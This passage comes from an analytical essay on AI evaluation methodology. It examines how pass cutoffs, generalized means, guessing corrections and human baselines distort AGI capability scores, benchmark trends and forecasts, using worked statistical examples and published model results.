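|---|---|---|
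| Best model in 2024 without extended reasoning | 50.1% | 0.01 |
| Human experts with a 15-minute limit | 53.7% | 0.28 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 57.7% | 0.89 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, lowest of the four models in 2026 | 61.4% | Over 0.99 |

A system exactly as accurate as the human experts would pass the cutoff more than a quarter of the time. A system as accurate as o1-preview would fail about one time in nine, and two independent tests of it would give different results 19% of the time. The 2026 models are far enough above 55% that luck with the questions should rarely change whether they pass.

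Which questions are counted can also change a score. The test is supposed to be in English, but 87 of its 503 items contain Chinese characters. SK Telecom's researchers removed those items for their main comparison, and also scored the same answers with them included. A.X K2 scored 62.2% on all 503 items and 63.9% on the remaining 416, while the other three models' scores fell by 0.1 to 0.6 points when the items were removed. None of the models was near the 55% cutoff, but a model at 54% with the same gain as A.X K2 would have crossed it with the same answers.

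Hendrycks and colleagues also require a hallucination rate below 1% for this point, measured on a separate test of whether a model's statements match a source text. Systems with true rates near this cutoff are also hard to classify. If the test had 1,000 items, a system with a true rate of 0.8% would score below 1% only 72% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1.2% would do so 24% of the time. A system with a true accuracy of 57.7% on LongBench v2 and a true hallucination rate of 0.8% meets both conditions, but if the two results are independent, it would pass both tests on only 64% of attempts.

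## What the jumps do to an overall score

When a scheme awards points in steps, the total also changes in steps. Suppose six abilities are worth two points each, and a system is so close to every cutoff that it has a 50% chance of passing each test. It earns six points on average, but its total in a single rating can be any even number from 0 to 12.

### Independent errors

If the test results are independent, the variances of the separate credits add up:

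variance of the total = Σ *Aᵢ*² *qᵢ*(1 − *qᵢ*),

where *Aᵢ* is the allotment of ability *i* and *qᵢ* is the pass probability. Each ability in the example contributes 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the total has a variance of 6 and a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4 points. With straight-line credit on 400-item tests and true accuracies near 85%, the standard deviation would be 0.09 points.

Because the formula squares the allotments, large ones add disproportionately to the variance. A four-point ability, such as avoiding hallucinations, adds as much variance as four two-point abilities if each has a pass probability of one half.

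Two independent ratings of the system in the example would differ by four points or more 39% of the time. They would give the same total 23% of the time, but the same result on all six abilities only one time in 64. An unchanged total is therefore weak evidence that the profile is unchanged. Reynolds suggests reporting the average size of the individual changes, ignoring direction, alongside the net change, so that readers can see when gains and losses offset each other.

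Chance errors partly cancel as a scheme adds abilities. With 24 such abilities instead of six, the standard deviation doubles to 4.9 points but the maximum score rises from 12 to 48, so the standard deviation falls from 20% of the maximum to 10%.

Averaging over many ratings doesn't always remove the error. A system with a true accuracy of 84% on all six tests should get no points under an 85% cutoff, but it would average 3.3 because luck can only raise its score. If three of its accuracies were 84% and three were 86%, it should get six points and would average about 5.8. The errors nearly cancel in the second case only because the system is just above the cutoff as often as it is just below.

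### Errors with a shared cause

The results are not independent when something affects several tests at once. If every pair of results in the six-ability example has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the total is 6 + 30*ρ*. At *ρ* = 0.5 the standard deviation is 4.6 points. At *ρ* = 1 it is 6 points, and the system scores either 0 or 12.

Suppose a change of prompt format lowers a system's true accuracy from 87% to 83% on all six tests. The system would average 10.4 points before the change and 1.5 after it. Under straight-line credit, the same change would lower its score by about half a point.

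Shifts of that size are plausible. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites an earlier finding that the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, varied by a median of 6.4 percentage points across 320 formats and 53 tasks. But that figure doesn't show whether the same format was best for every task. If the best format differs between tasks, many of the shifts will cancel in the total. *Brittlebench* (2026) offers a method for separating variation due to task difficulty from variation due to prompts. To estimate the error in a total, evaluators would also need to know how often one prompt moves several test scores in the same direction.

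Scoring software is a more predictable shared cause. Rigid answer matching can only lower accuracies, so its errors on one ability never offset its errors on another. It also may not affect all models equally. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, replacing rigid matching with a language-model judge made the rankings of four open models more consistent, raising the rank correlation from 0.31 to 0.92.

### Averages that penalize weak abilities

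A sum treats a point as equally valuable wherever a system earns it. Several researchers have proposed averages that give more influence to the weakest abilities. Most belong to the family of generalized means. For *n* abilities with scores *s₁* to *sₙ*, the generalized mean with exponent *p* is

*Mₚ* = [(*s₁ᵖ* + *s₂ᵖ* + … + *sₙᵖ*) / *n*]^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, (*s₁* × *s₂* × … × *sₙ*)^(1/*n*). With *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, *n* / (1/*s₁* + … + 1/*sₙ*). The lower the exponent, the closer the result is to the lowest score. If all the scores are equal, every mean equals that score.

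*VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for long AI-generated videos, uses a geometric mean to combine three aspects of quality. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 have the same arithmetic mean as scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.05, but their geometric means are 0.600 and 0.335. *VAHBench* rejects using the lowest score as the overall score because it doesn't rise when only the other aspects improve.

These averages can greatly magnify a jump in credit. Suppose nine of the ten broad abilities in an AGI score are at 60%, and the tenth rises from 0% to 10% because the system passes a test worth one point. Passing a second one-point test then raises it to 20%.

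| Average | Tenth ability at 0% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 54 | 55 | 56 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 50 | 54 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Minimum | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The first pass adds one point to the arithmetic mean and 50 to the geometric mean. The second pass, worth the same as the first in the original scheme, adds less than four points to the geometric mean. If the system has a 50% probability of passing the first test and never passes the second, the standard deviation due to chance alone is 0.5 points for the arithmetic mean and 25 for the geometric mean.

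### The coherence-based measure

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, first released in October 2025, Fares Fourati avoids choosing a single exponent. He calculates the generalized mean of the ten broad abilities for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results:

coherence score = ½ ∫ *Mₚ* d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1.

Fourati applied this to the published profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5, using the 58% that Hendrycks and colleagues later corrected to 57%.

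| Exponent | Type of mean | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | In between | 16 | 50 |
| 0 | Geometric | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | In between | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 0 | 0 |
| Average from −1 to 1 | Coherence score | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, so its geometric mean should also be zero. The reported mean is 16 because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without such a replacement, the formula would require dividing by zero when the exponent is negative.

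He describes the replacement value, one millionth, as a minimum detectable competence or a noise floor. But the smallest nonzero score for a broad ability is far higher, at 10%, and the choice of floor has a large effect. With a floor of 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39 and its coherence score about 36. With a floor of 5%, half the smallest nonzero score, the geometric mean would be 46. GPT-5's 24% therefore depends heavily on a constant unrelated to its test results.

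Fourati also simulated a model with GPT-5's other scores and 30% for memory storage. The arithmetic mean rises from 58 to 61, while his formula gives a coherence score of about 55, more than twice GPT-5's. He says such increases suggest that modest improvements in the weakest abilities can greatly improve coherence. But much of the increase comes from moving the memory storage score off the floor. In the example with nine abilities at 60%, the single one-point pass raises the coherence score from 23 to 49.

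### What a zero means

How much a zero should lower an average depends on what the zero represents. Sometimes it represents a missing ability, as with GPT-4's zero for speech recognition, since the rated version could not process audio. GPT-5's zero for memory storage is nearly as clear, although Hendrycks and colleagues describe it in their discussion as a score "near 0%" and say that the model lacks "appreciable" storage.

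Some zeros mean only that the system missed a cutoff. Under the 5% cutoff for hallucinations, a system with a 6% error rate gets the same zero as one with a 60% rate. GPT-5 gets a zero for visual reasoning despite 70.8% accuracy on one of the five required tests.

The difference matters more when a geometric mean is also used within a broad ability, as Fourati does in an appendix. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19% if the five narrow abilities are weighted by their allotted points, and to 5% if they count equally. A single zero for adaptation, which is worth one point, causes both drops. If GPT-5 had earned that point, its weighted geometric mean for reasoning would have been 76%. Fourati regards the lower figures as evidence that the published domain scores are inflated, and calls the overall 24% an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. That conclusion requires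 each zero to mean that the ability is almost entirely absent, which the credit rules don't establish.

A small test can also produce a zero by chance. A system with a true accuracy of 5% would get every question wrong on a 20-item test 36% of the time. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) uses a floor to guard against this in a geometric mean of three measures of stability: whether a system's profile persists, whether it retains what it learns and whether it corrects its errors. This floor is also typically one millionth, which is too small for the purpose. If two of the measures are 0.9 and the third is really 0.05, the geometric mean is 0.34. If the third comes out as zero by chance, the mean with the floor is only 0.009. A higher floor would reduce this error, but *VAHBench* notes that it would also make all the scores below it indistinguishable.

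### Whether imbalance should lower the total

The main argument for penalizing imbalance is that some weaknesses limit everything else a system does. A system that retains nothing between sessions cannot build on experience, however fast it calculates. But in an arithmetic mean, ten points for speed offset ten missing points for memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* interprets the definition of AGI as requiring human-level performance across the entire profile, which a high average cannot establish.

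Fourati adds that people who do well in one ability tend to do well in others, and that a weak working memory can limit reasoning. But the correlation between abilities doesn't show that one is necessary for another, and it may not hold for AI systems. He also notes that GPT-5's 24% is closer than its arithmetic mean of 58% to its scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which two versions of the model got about 10% and 18%. However, percentages from different tests have no common scale, and scores on an easier set of puzzles would have matched the arithmetic mean.

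A practical objection to these averages is that they are most sensitive to low scores, where step credit is least precise. In a geometric mean, a small gain for an ability at 10% counts six times as much as the same gain for one at 60%, and the ratio grows without limit as the lower score approaches zero. A scheme that gives 1% and 9% the same credit is therefore poorly suited to such a formula.

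Finer credit would remove much of the problem. In the example with nine abilities at 60%, the geometric mean is 40 if the tenth is at 1%, 47 at 5% and 50 at 10%. The geometric mean still penalizes the weakness, but the outcome no longer depends on one pass. Fourati's second dataset consists of 17 benchmark accuracies for each model, with no cutoffs and no zeros. GPT-5.1's arithmetic mean on these benchmarks is 58, the same figure he used for GPT-5, but its geometric mean is 40, compared with 16 for GPT-5. The two sets of tests are too different for these figures to show which model is better, but the second set shows that an uneven profile does not have to make the geometric mean collapse.

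Even with finer credit, designers would have to decide how much one ability can make up for another. Fourati recommends publishing the arithmetic mean and the coherence score together because they measure different things.

### A range beside the total

Reynolds proposes printing a range next to the AGI score. His sample line gives 58% with equal weights and 52–61% with weights based on how closely each ability is associated with general intelligence in people and whether other abilities depend on it. The range comes from varying the balance between those two factors. It does not include test error, so a system with a narrow range could still gain or lose several points when an evaluator repeats the tests.

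The range also depends on which weights the evaluator considers. Reynolds gives an illustrative set that allots 14 points to reasoning, 13 to mathematics and 7 to memory storage. Those weights would give GPT-5 a score of about 64, which is outside the range in his sample line and above its equal-weight score of 57. He treats a difference of more than ten points between the two scores as a sign of an uneven profile. GPT-5's scores differ by only seven points despite its zero for memory, so his check would not flag one of the most uneven profiles published.

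To calculate a range for chance error, an evaluator needs the result on every item. The evaluator can repeatedly draw a new sample from the items on each test, recalculate the accuracies, apply the cutoffs and add up the points. The range is the middle 95% of the totals. For a system with 51 secure points and the six borderline abilities from the first example, about 97% of ratings would fall between 53 and 61. To include error from causes the tests share, the evaluator would also have to run all the tests with several prompt formats and use the same format throughout each simulated rating. The published AGI profiles give points instead of item results, so outsiders cannot calculate such a range for GPT-5.

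The research group Epoch AI already publishes lower and upper figures for most models in its overall capability index, which is not a percentage. GPT-5 Pro is estimated at 150.3, with a range of 148.9 to 152.5, and GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1, with a range of 153.0 to 157.2. These ranges don't overlap, but the range for Gemini 3 Pro, 151.3 to 155.1, overlaps both. The ranges show readers which differences are large compared with the uncertainty.

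For a per-ability score, separate ranges for chance and for the choice of weights would be more useful than a combined one. More testing can narrow the range for chance, but it can't settle a disagreement about how much memory matters. Both ranges leave out other sources of error, such as a test that doesn't isolate the ability it is supposed to measure. Burnell and colleagues include this possibility in the uncertainty they want evaluators to quantify for each ability. Resampling the items of such a test would still measure the wrong quantity, even if the resulting range were narrow.

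## How cutoffs distort progress over time

A longer test reduces chance error, but a cutoff can still misrepresent progress. Suppose an evaluator could measure true accuracy exactly and rated four versions of one system on the ability in the running example, where accuracy above 85% earns two points.

| Version | True accuracy | Credit with the cutoff | Credit on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
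| 1 | 40% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 84% | 0 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 86% | 2 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 99% | 2 | 1.98 |

The system earns both points for its smallest improvement, from 84% to 86%, and none for its largest, from 40% to 84%. The last improvement also earns nothing, although it cuts wrong answers from 56 in 400 to four, which could determine whether anyone still has to check the system's work. Someone who saw only the credits would think all the progress came between versions 2 and 3.

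### The hallucination cutoff

A system earns the AGI score's four points for avoiding hallucinations only if its hallucination rate on SimpleQA is below 5%, with search and other tools switched off. SimpleQA is an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, and its grader marks each response as correct, wrong or not attempted. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say how to calculate the rate. Khoja and Hiscott count false answers as a share of all questions, and put GPT-5 above 30%.

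The table's 2024 figures come from OpenAI's paper on the benchmark, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, and the 2025 figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*. The 2026 figure comes from AI Stats, a website that collects published results.

| System | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Earns the four points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 38% | 1% | 61% | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 5% | 75% | 20% | No |
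| o4-mini (2025) | 24% | 1% | 75% | No |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini (2025) | 22% | 52% | 26% | No |
| GPT-5-thinking (2025) | 55% | 5% | 40% | No |
| Ernie 5.0 (2026) | 75% | Unknown | At most 25% | Only if it declined over 20% |

The rate fell by a third from GPT-4o to GPT-5-thinking, and by almost two-thirds between OpenAI's two small models, o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini, but neither improvement earns any credit. A system with 217 wrong answers gets no points, while one with 216 gets all four. Eliminating those 216 errors would add nothing to its score.

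The results for newer models are harder to convert into points because AI Stats lists accuracy, which doesn't show how often a model guessed when it didn't know. Baidu's Ernie 5.0 would pass only if it declined at least four-fifths of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, listed at 72.1%, would have to decline a similar share. The site also lists 93.4% for DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, but that score probably comes from a run with a search tool, which isn't allowed for the AGI score. On these figures, none of the three newer models clearly passes.

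### Passing by declining to answer

A system that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero. More generally, if a system answers a share *t* of the questions and gets a share *g* of those right, its rate is

*t*(1 − *g*).

A system that answers every question needs more than 95% accuracy to pass, but one that gets half of its answers right can pass by attempting fewer than 10% of the questions. Claude 3 Haiku got only about a fifth of its answers right. At that rate, it could pass by attempting about 6% of the questions, and would answer little more than 1% of the test correctly.

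An evaluator could instead divide the wrong answers by the number of attempts. This would stop a system that mostly guesses from passing, but not one that answers ten easy questions correctly and declines the rest. The choice also changes which model looks better. GPT-5-thinking-mini gets 26% of all questions wrong, compared with 40% for GPT-5-thinking, but 54% of its attempts are wrong, compared with 42%.

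Some credit for declining is reasonable, because the ability being rated is not making things up, and the AGI score measures general knowledge separately. Khoja and Hiscott write that a good system should often refuse when uncertain. They also report that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinate far less often than OpenAI's, and the table suggests that declining accounts for part of that difference in the older models. But a system that declines nearly everything hasn't shown that it can tell what it knows from what it doesn't.

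The cutoff lets a system that never answers earn full credit, but so would a linear score based on the same rate. Requiring a minimum share of correct answers would close this loophole, though the designers would then have to justify a second threshold. Under the current rules, a grader can deny the points to such a system, because passing SimpleQA is necessary but not sufficient to earn them.

### Five visual tests and one rating

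To earn the two points for visual reasoning, an AI system must score more than 80% on each of five tests. SpatialViz-Bench, which tests mental rotation and folding, has 1,180 program-generated multiple-choice questions. According to Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench* page, people score about 82% on it and current models score far lower, so a typical person would pass by only about two percentage points. ERQA asks questions about physical actions, such as which path a zipper should follow.

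| Test | GPT-5 | Later leading model |
|---|---|---|
| SPACE | 70.8% on part of the test | – |
| SpatialViz-Bench | Far below 82% | Far below 82% |
| CharXiv | 81.1%, using code | 88.7%, using code (GPT-5.2) |
| ERQA | 65.7% | – |
| ClockBench | 8.4% | 50.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| **Points for visual reasoning** | **0** | **0** |

The CharXiv and ERQA scores are OpenAI's own. The models could run code on the CharXiv charts, for example to enlarge part of an image, and a stricter grader might not allow that.

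Clock-reading scores show how much models can improve while their credit stays at zero. When ClockBench appeared in September 2025, the technology news site The Decoder reported that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, compared with 89.1% for people. On a later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a model from Alibaba led with 39.4%. The same leaderboard lists GPT-5 at 11.1% with its "high" reasoning setting and 32.8% for the chat version, so the choice of version makes a large difference. By April 2026 the best score was 50.1%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Agarwal (2026), in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*, identifies the model as GPT-5.4 High and gives its score as 50.6%.

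GPT-5.4 failed ClockBench, so even perfect scores on SPACE and ERQA would not have earned it any points. In a plain average of the five tests, the improvement from 8.4% to 50.1% alone would add more than eight percentage points. Stronger models have appeared since April, and one may have passed. Epoch AI also takes its SpatialViz-Bench results from the benchmark's paper, so the newest models may be missing there too.

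The Center for AI Safety, where several of the AGI score's creators work, publishes both averages and cutoff-based scores. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a dashboard that ranks models by their average score on five vision tests, including mental visualization and embodied reasoning. The dashboard also tracks progress towards AGI under the 2025 definition. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro beat models only weeks older by more than ten percentage points on some of the dashboard's tests. A gain like that raises an average immediately, but it changes the AGI score only if the model crosses a cutoff.

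### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about a similar effect in language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near chance as models get larger, then rises sharply. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

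In arithmetic with three-digit numbers, for example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and performance jumped at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jump came at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of questions from 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model remained at chance. Its developers thought the model's design might be to blame, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with a broadly similar design and 540 billion parameters.

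Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), proposed that the scoring produces most of these jumps. Their argument starts from tokens, the pieces of text that a model predicts one at a time. Suppose that a model with *N* parameters gets each token right with probability

*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α),

where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative, so *p* rises smoothly with size. If an answer has *L* tokens and counts only when all of them are right, accuracy is about *pᴸ*, treating the tokens as independent. The expected number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*), which falls in proportion as *p* rises. For an answer with five tokens:

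| Chance that each token is right | Fully correct answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

Each row has half a wrong token fewer than the row before, but accuracy rises by 5 points at the first step and by 26 at the last. A rating with an 85% cutoff adds a second threshold. It would give no credit to any system in the table, because five-token answers reach 85% accuracy only when *p* reaches about 0.97.

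Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four sizes of GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped for the longer answers. When they scored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct each answer, the improvement was gradual. They also gave the models more problems, since a short test can make a low accuracy look like zero. With the larger test, even the smallest models did better than chance.

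For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, over 92% appeared under one of two scoring rules, one that requires the output to match the target exactly and one that gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. When they rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer, the jumps in its scores disappeared.

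The researchers also created a jump deliberately. They trained small networks of different sizes to reconstruct photographs, then measured the share of images whose error fell below a fixed limit. By that measure, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. This is the closest parallel to a pass threshold, because the researchers chose the limit themselves.

### Replies and later evidence

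Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism, noting that exact matching can hide gradual improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability of the right answer improved in small models while accuracy stayed flat. But they considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where no long answer has to be perfect. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a cutoff, since a model gets credit only when the right option is the one it rates most probable. The probability it gives that option can rise from 10% to 30% without changing its score if another option is still more probable.

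*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) challenges that reply with evidence from models at different stages of training. It plots scores on MMLU and a Chinese equivalent against a model's average prediction error on its training text, instead of against its size. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all stayed flat until the error fell below a certain level and then improved, so changing to a continuous score did not remove the turning point. A turning point is a weaker finding than a sudden jump, though, since performance can start to improve at a definite point and still improve gradually from there.

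The clearest counterexample is a designed retrieval task, described in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), that a network cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. Awarding partial credit would not remove that requirement. It is much less certain that many everyday abilities have such a strict requirement.

Work since 2025 has found abrupt changes in small models too. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in random seed, the number that sets their starting values and the order of their training data. In an addition task, the models' scores fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous score based on the worst-predicted token. In such cases, each model either learns the skill or doesn't, and a larger model may have a better chance of learning it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in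 Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output changed abruptly together. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not all of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that a metric's relationship to mastery of the task matters as well as its mathematical form. An accountant has little use for a sum with four of its five digits right, so a jump in fully correct answers can be a real jump in usefulness even if the underlying skill grew steadily. The same argument can justify a pass threshold, but only if reaching the cutoff changes something in practice. That is plausible for an error rate at which people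 stop checking a system's work, but much less so for 80% on ClockBench.

Evidence from both sides supports the conclusion that a jump in a thresholded score does not show whether the ability itself jumped, since gradual and sudden improvement can both produce one. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs the accuracies from before and after the jump, and preferably a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers.

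### Trends in the percentage "proficient"

The same problem occurred on a large scale in American schools. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, states judged schools mainly by the percentage of pupils who scored above a "proficient" cutoff, with a goal of 100%. Ho (2008), in *The Problem with "Proficiency"*, showed that this percentage gives a limited and unrepresentative picture of trends, gaps between groups and changes in those gaps, because all three, as measured this way, depend on where the cutoff lies.

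Suppose two groups of pupils have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 0.5 and −0.5. If every pupil then improves by 0.3, the gap between the averages is still 1.

| Cutoff | Higher group | Lower group | Gap between the percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 93% to 96% | 69% to 79% | Narrows from 24 to 18 points |
| 0 | 69% to 79% | 31% to 42% | Narrows from 38 to 37 points |
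| 1 | 31% to 42% | 7% to 12% | Widens from 24 to 31 points |

The lower-scoring group seems to be catching up quickly when the cutoff is low and falling behind when it is high. This happens because most scores lie close to a group's average, so a small improvement moves many pupils past a cutoff near that average but few past one far from it.

Cutoffs can also distort comparisons of AI developers by the number of abilities their models pass. If one developer's models score just below the cutoffs on many abilities and a rival's do not, the same gain in accuracy will raise the first developer's total much more. Newspapers could then report that it had pulled ahead, although both had improved by the same amount.

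Cutoffs can also change what people work on. Ho, in *Beyond the Bubble*, refers to growing evidence that the proficiency rule encouraged teachers to concentrate on pupils just below the line, who made disproportionate gains. A developer that wanted a higher AGI score would have a similar reason to neglect abilities far below their cutoffs or already above them. With only two models rated so far, there is little sign that developers are aiming at the score, but the incentive would grow if governments or investors relied on it.

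### Forecasting from stepped scores

The published AGI scores offer very little to extrapolate from. GPT-4 scored 27 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 57 in August 2025, a gain of 30 points in 29 months. At that rate, a model would pass 95 around October 2028. But ten of the 30 points came from adding image and audio processing. Without those ten, the rate is 20 points in 29 months, and the date moves to spring 2030. Both calculations also assume that the remaining points are about as hard to earn as the earlier ones. The remaining points include the ten for long-term memory storage, where both models scored zero.

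Khoja and Hiscott use a better method, which is to examine the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points and judge what kind of advance each one needs. They think most need ordinary research and engineering, while memory storage needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja uses those judgments to estimate a 50% chance of passing 95% by the end of 2028. That estimate is close to the first extrapolation, but the agreement is weak evidence for either.

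When accuracy scores are available, a forecaster can project them first and then apply the cutoff. On part of SPACE, scores rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 70.8% for GPT-5 in August 2025, or 1.8 points a month. At that rate, they would reach the 80% cutoff in January 2026. The best ClockBench score rose by about 5 points a month between September 2025 and April 2026, and at that rate would reach the cutoff around October 2026. These estimates are crude because each uses only two results, but they suggest that GPT-5's zero for visual reasoning is a poor guide to newer models, and that a rater should test ClockBench again before repeating that zero.

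The rule requires all five tests, so the two points are forecast for the latest of the five crossing dates. A forecaster who had only the ratings would see zeros for GPT-4 and GPT-5, perhaps several more, and then a 2. The zeros would not indicate when the rating would change.

A continuous index makes it easier to estimate a trend and its uncertainty, because each new leading model adds a data point even if it passes no new cutoff. Epoch AI reports that the leading score on its capability index has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without extended reasoning. Time horizons, which express ability as the length of task a system can complete, have the same advantage. However, no value of Epoch AI's index corresponds to having every ability on a list, so a forecaster who wants to predict when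 one system will have them all still needs the separate accuracies and a standard for each.

A Stanford HAI article on research by Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that AGI will be foreseeable. That may be too optimistic, even if the researchers' explanation of most jumps is right. Forecasters would have to know in advance which continuous measure to follow and what level of it is enough. Wei and colleagues had such a measure for their six tasks but still could not use it to predict the model size at which accuracy would rise.

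Long-term memory storage is the hardest case because its published ratings are zeros, given without accuracies. One of its tests asks a system to recall a list of 10 to 20 words after the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience. To pass, the system must recall at least 90% of the words, and at least 90% of the words it gives must have been on the list. Successive models could improve from recalling none of the words to recalling 85% of them and still all be rated zero on that test.

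## Continuous credit from accuracy and from human percentiles

If the word-list test gave credit for every word recalled, the score would rise as a system improved from recalling none of the words to recalling 85% of them. Continuous credit has no cutoff, so one more correct answer changes it only slightly. Designers still have to decide which accuracies earn zero and full credit, and how quickly credit rises between them.

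### Straight-line credit

For an allotment *A*, the straight line is *c(a)* = *A* × *a*, which gives Models A and B their 1.68 and 1.72 points. An improvement from 50% to 52% earns as much as one from 96% to 98%, although the first eliminates one error in 25 and the second eliminates half.

Easy items can also supply much of the credit. Suppose 240 of the 400 items are so easy that nearly every current model gets them right. Those items are worth 1.2 of the two points, and only the other 160 distinguish models. Model A gets 96 of the 160 right (60%) and Model B gets 104 (65%). If the designers dropped the easy items, the models' credit would fall to 1.20 and 1.30 without any change in the models themselves.

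### Correction for guessing

A system that knows nothing still gets some multiple-choice questions right. Suppose each question has *K* options, and a system knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest. Its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*K*. Solving for *k* gives the usual correction:

*c(a)* = *A* × (*a* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*).

*STEER-ME* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning, expresses the same correction as a penalty. Each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses 1/(*K* − 1). With four options, Model A loses 21.3 points for its 64 wrong answers and scores 314.7 out of 400, which earns it 1.57 of the two points in the allotment. Model B gets 1.63.

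The correction matters most when a scheme combines different kinds of question. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests whether models understand industrial machines, includes questions made up of true-or-false statements as well as questions with four options. Guessing would produce a score of 50% on the true-or-false kind, but the same score on the four-option kind indicates some knowledge. The number of options also affects how much a system must know to reach a cutoff. To average 85%, a system that guesses when it doesn't know the answer must know 80% of the answers if there are four options, but only 70% if there are two, as in the PIQA test of physical common sense.

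To correct scores for random guessing, evaluators need to know how many answer options each question has. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes how the company rescaled each benchmark on its leaderboard so that random guessing scored 0 and a perfect result scored 100. For MMLU-Pro, the company assumed ten options per question. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, Hugging Face user ekurtic pointed out that about 17% of the questions had only three to nine. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, avoids this problem by correcting each question separately. Evaluators can also check a correction by scoring a program that has no relevant ability. In *FactoryBench*, such a program scored close to zero on two levels of the test after correction, but 6.2% on a third, because one type of question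 accepted too wide a range of answers.

The formula also assumes that a system either knows an answer or guesses blindly. A system that can always rule out two wrong options out of four and guesses between the other two averages 50%. The correction gives it a third of full credit, the same as a system that knows a third of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest.

The correction also doesn't make Models A and B easier to tell apart. With two options, it doubles both the gap between them and the chance error. Near the guessing level, that error can be mistaken for ability. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, therefore calculates a margin around 50% within which a score is not significantly different from guessing. For 400 two-option items and the usual 95% confidence level, the margin is 4.9 percentage points, so a corrected score of up to 9.8%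 could be due to luck.

### Credit scaled to a human baseline

Designers can also give full credit for matching people. If people average *h* on a test, the rule is

*c(a)* = *A* × min(*a*/*h*, 1).

If the human average is 90%, Model A gets 1.87 points and Model B gets 1.91. On ClockBench, people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, so GPT-5 would earn 0.19 out of 2 points for its 8.4% accuracy, and GPT-5.4 would earn 1.12 for its 50.1%.

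The "min" in the formula caps credit at two points. Without it, a perfect score on a test where people average 50% would earn four, which could make up for a missing ability elsewhere. But the cap hides progress above the human level. If people average 80% on the 400-item test, Models A and B both get 2.00, and so would a later model with no errors.

The choice of baseline can affect credit more than the system's performance does. The leaderboard for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles lists a human score of 100%. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, the benchmark's technical paper implies that the figure should be about 53%. A system that solved 53% of the puzzles would earn 1.06 points with the 100% baseline and the full two points with the 53% baseline.

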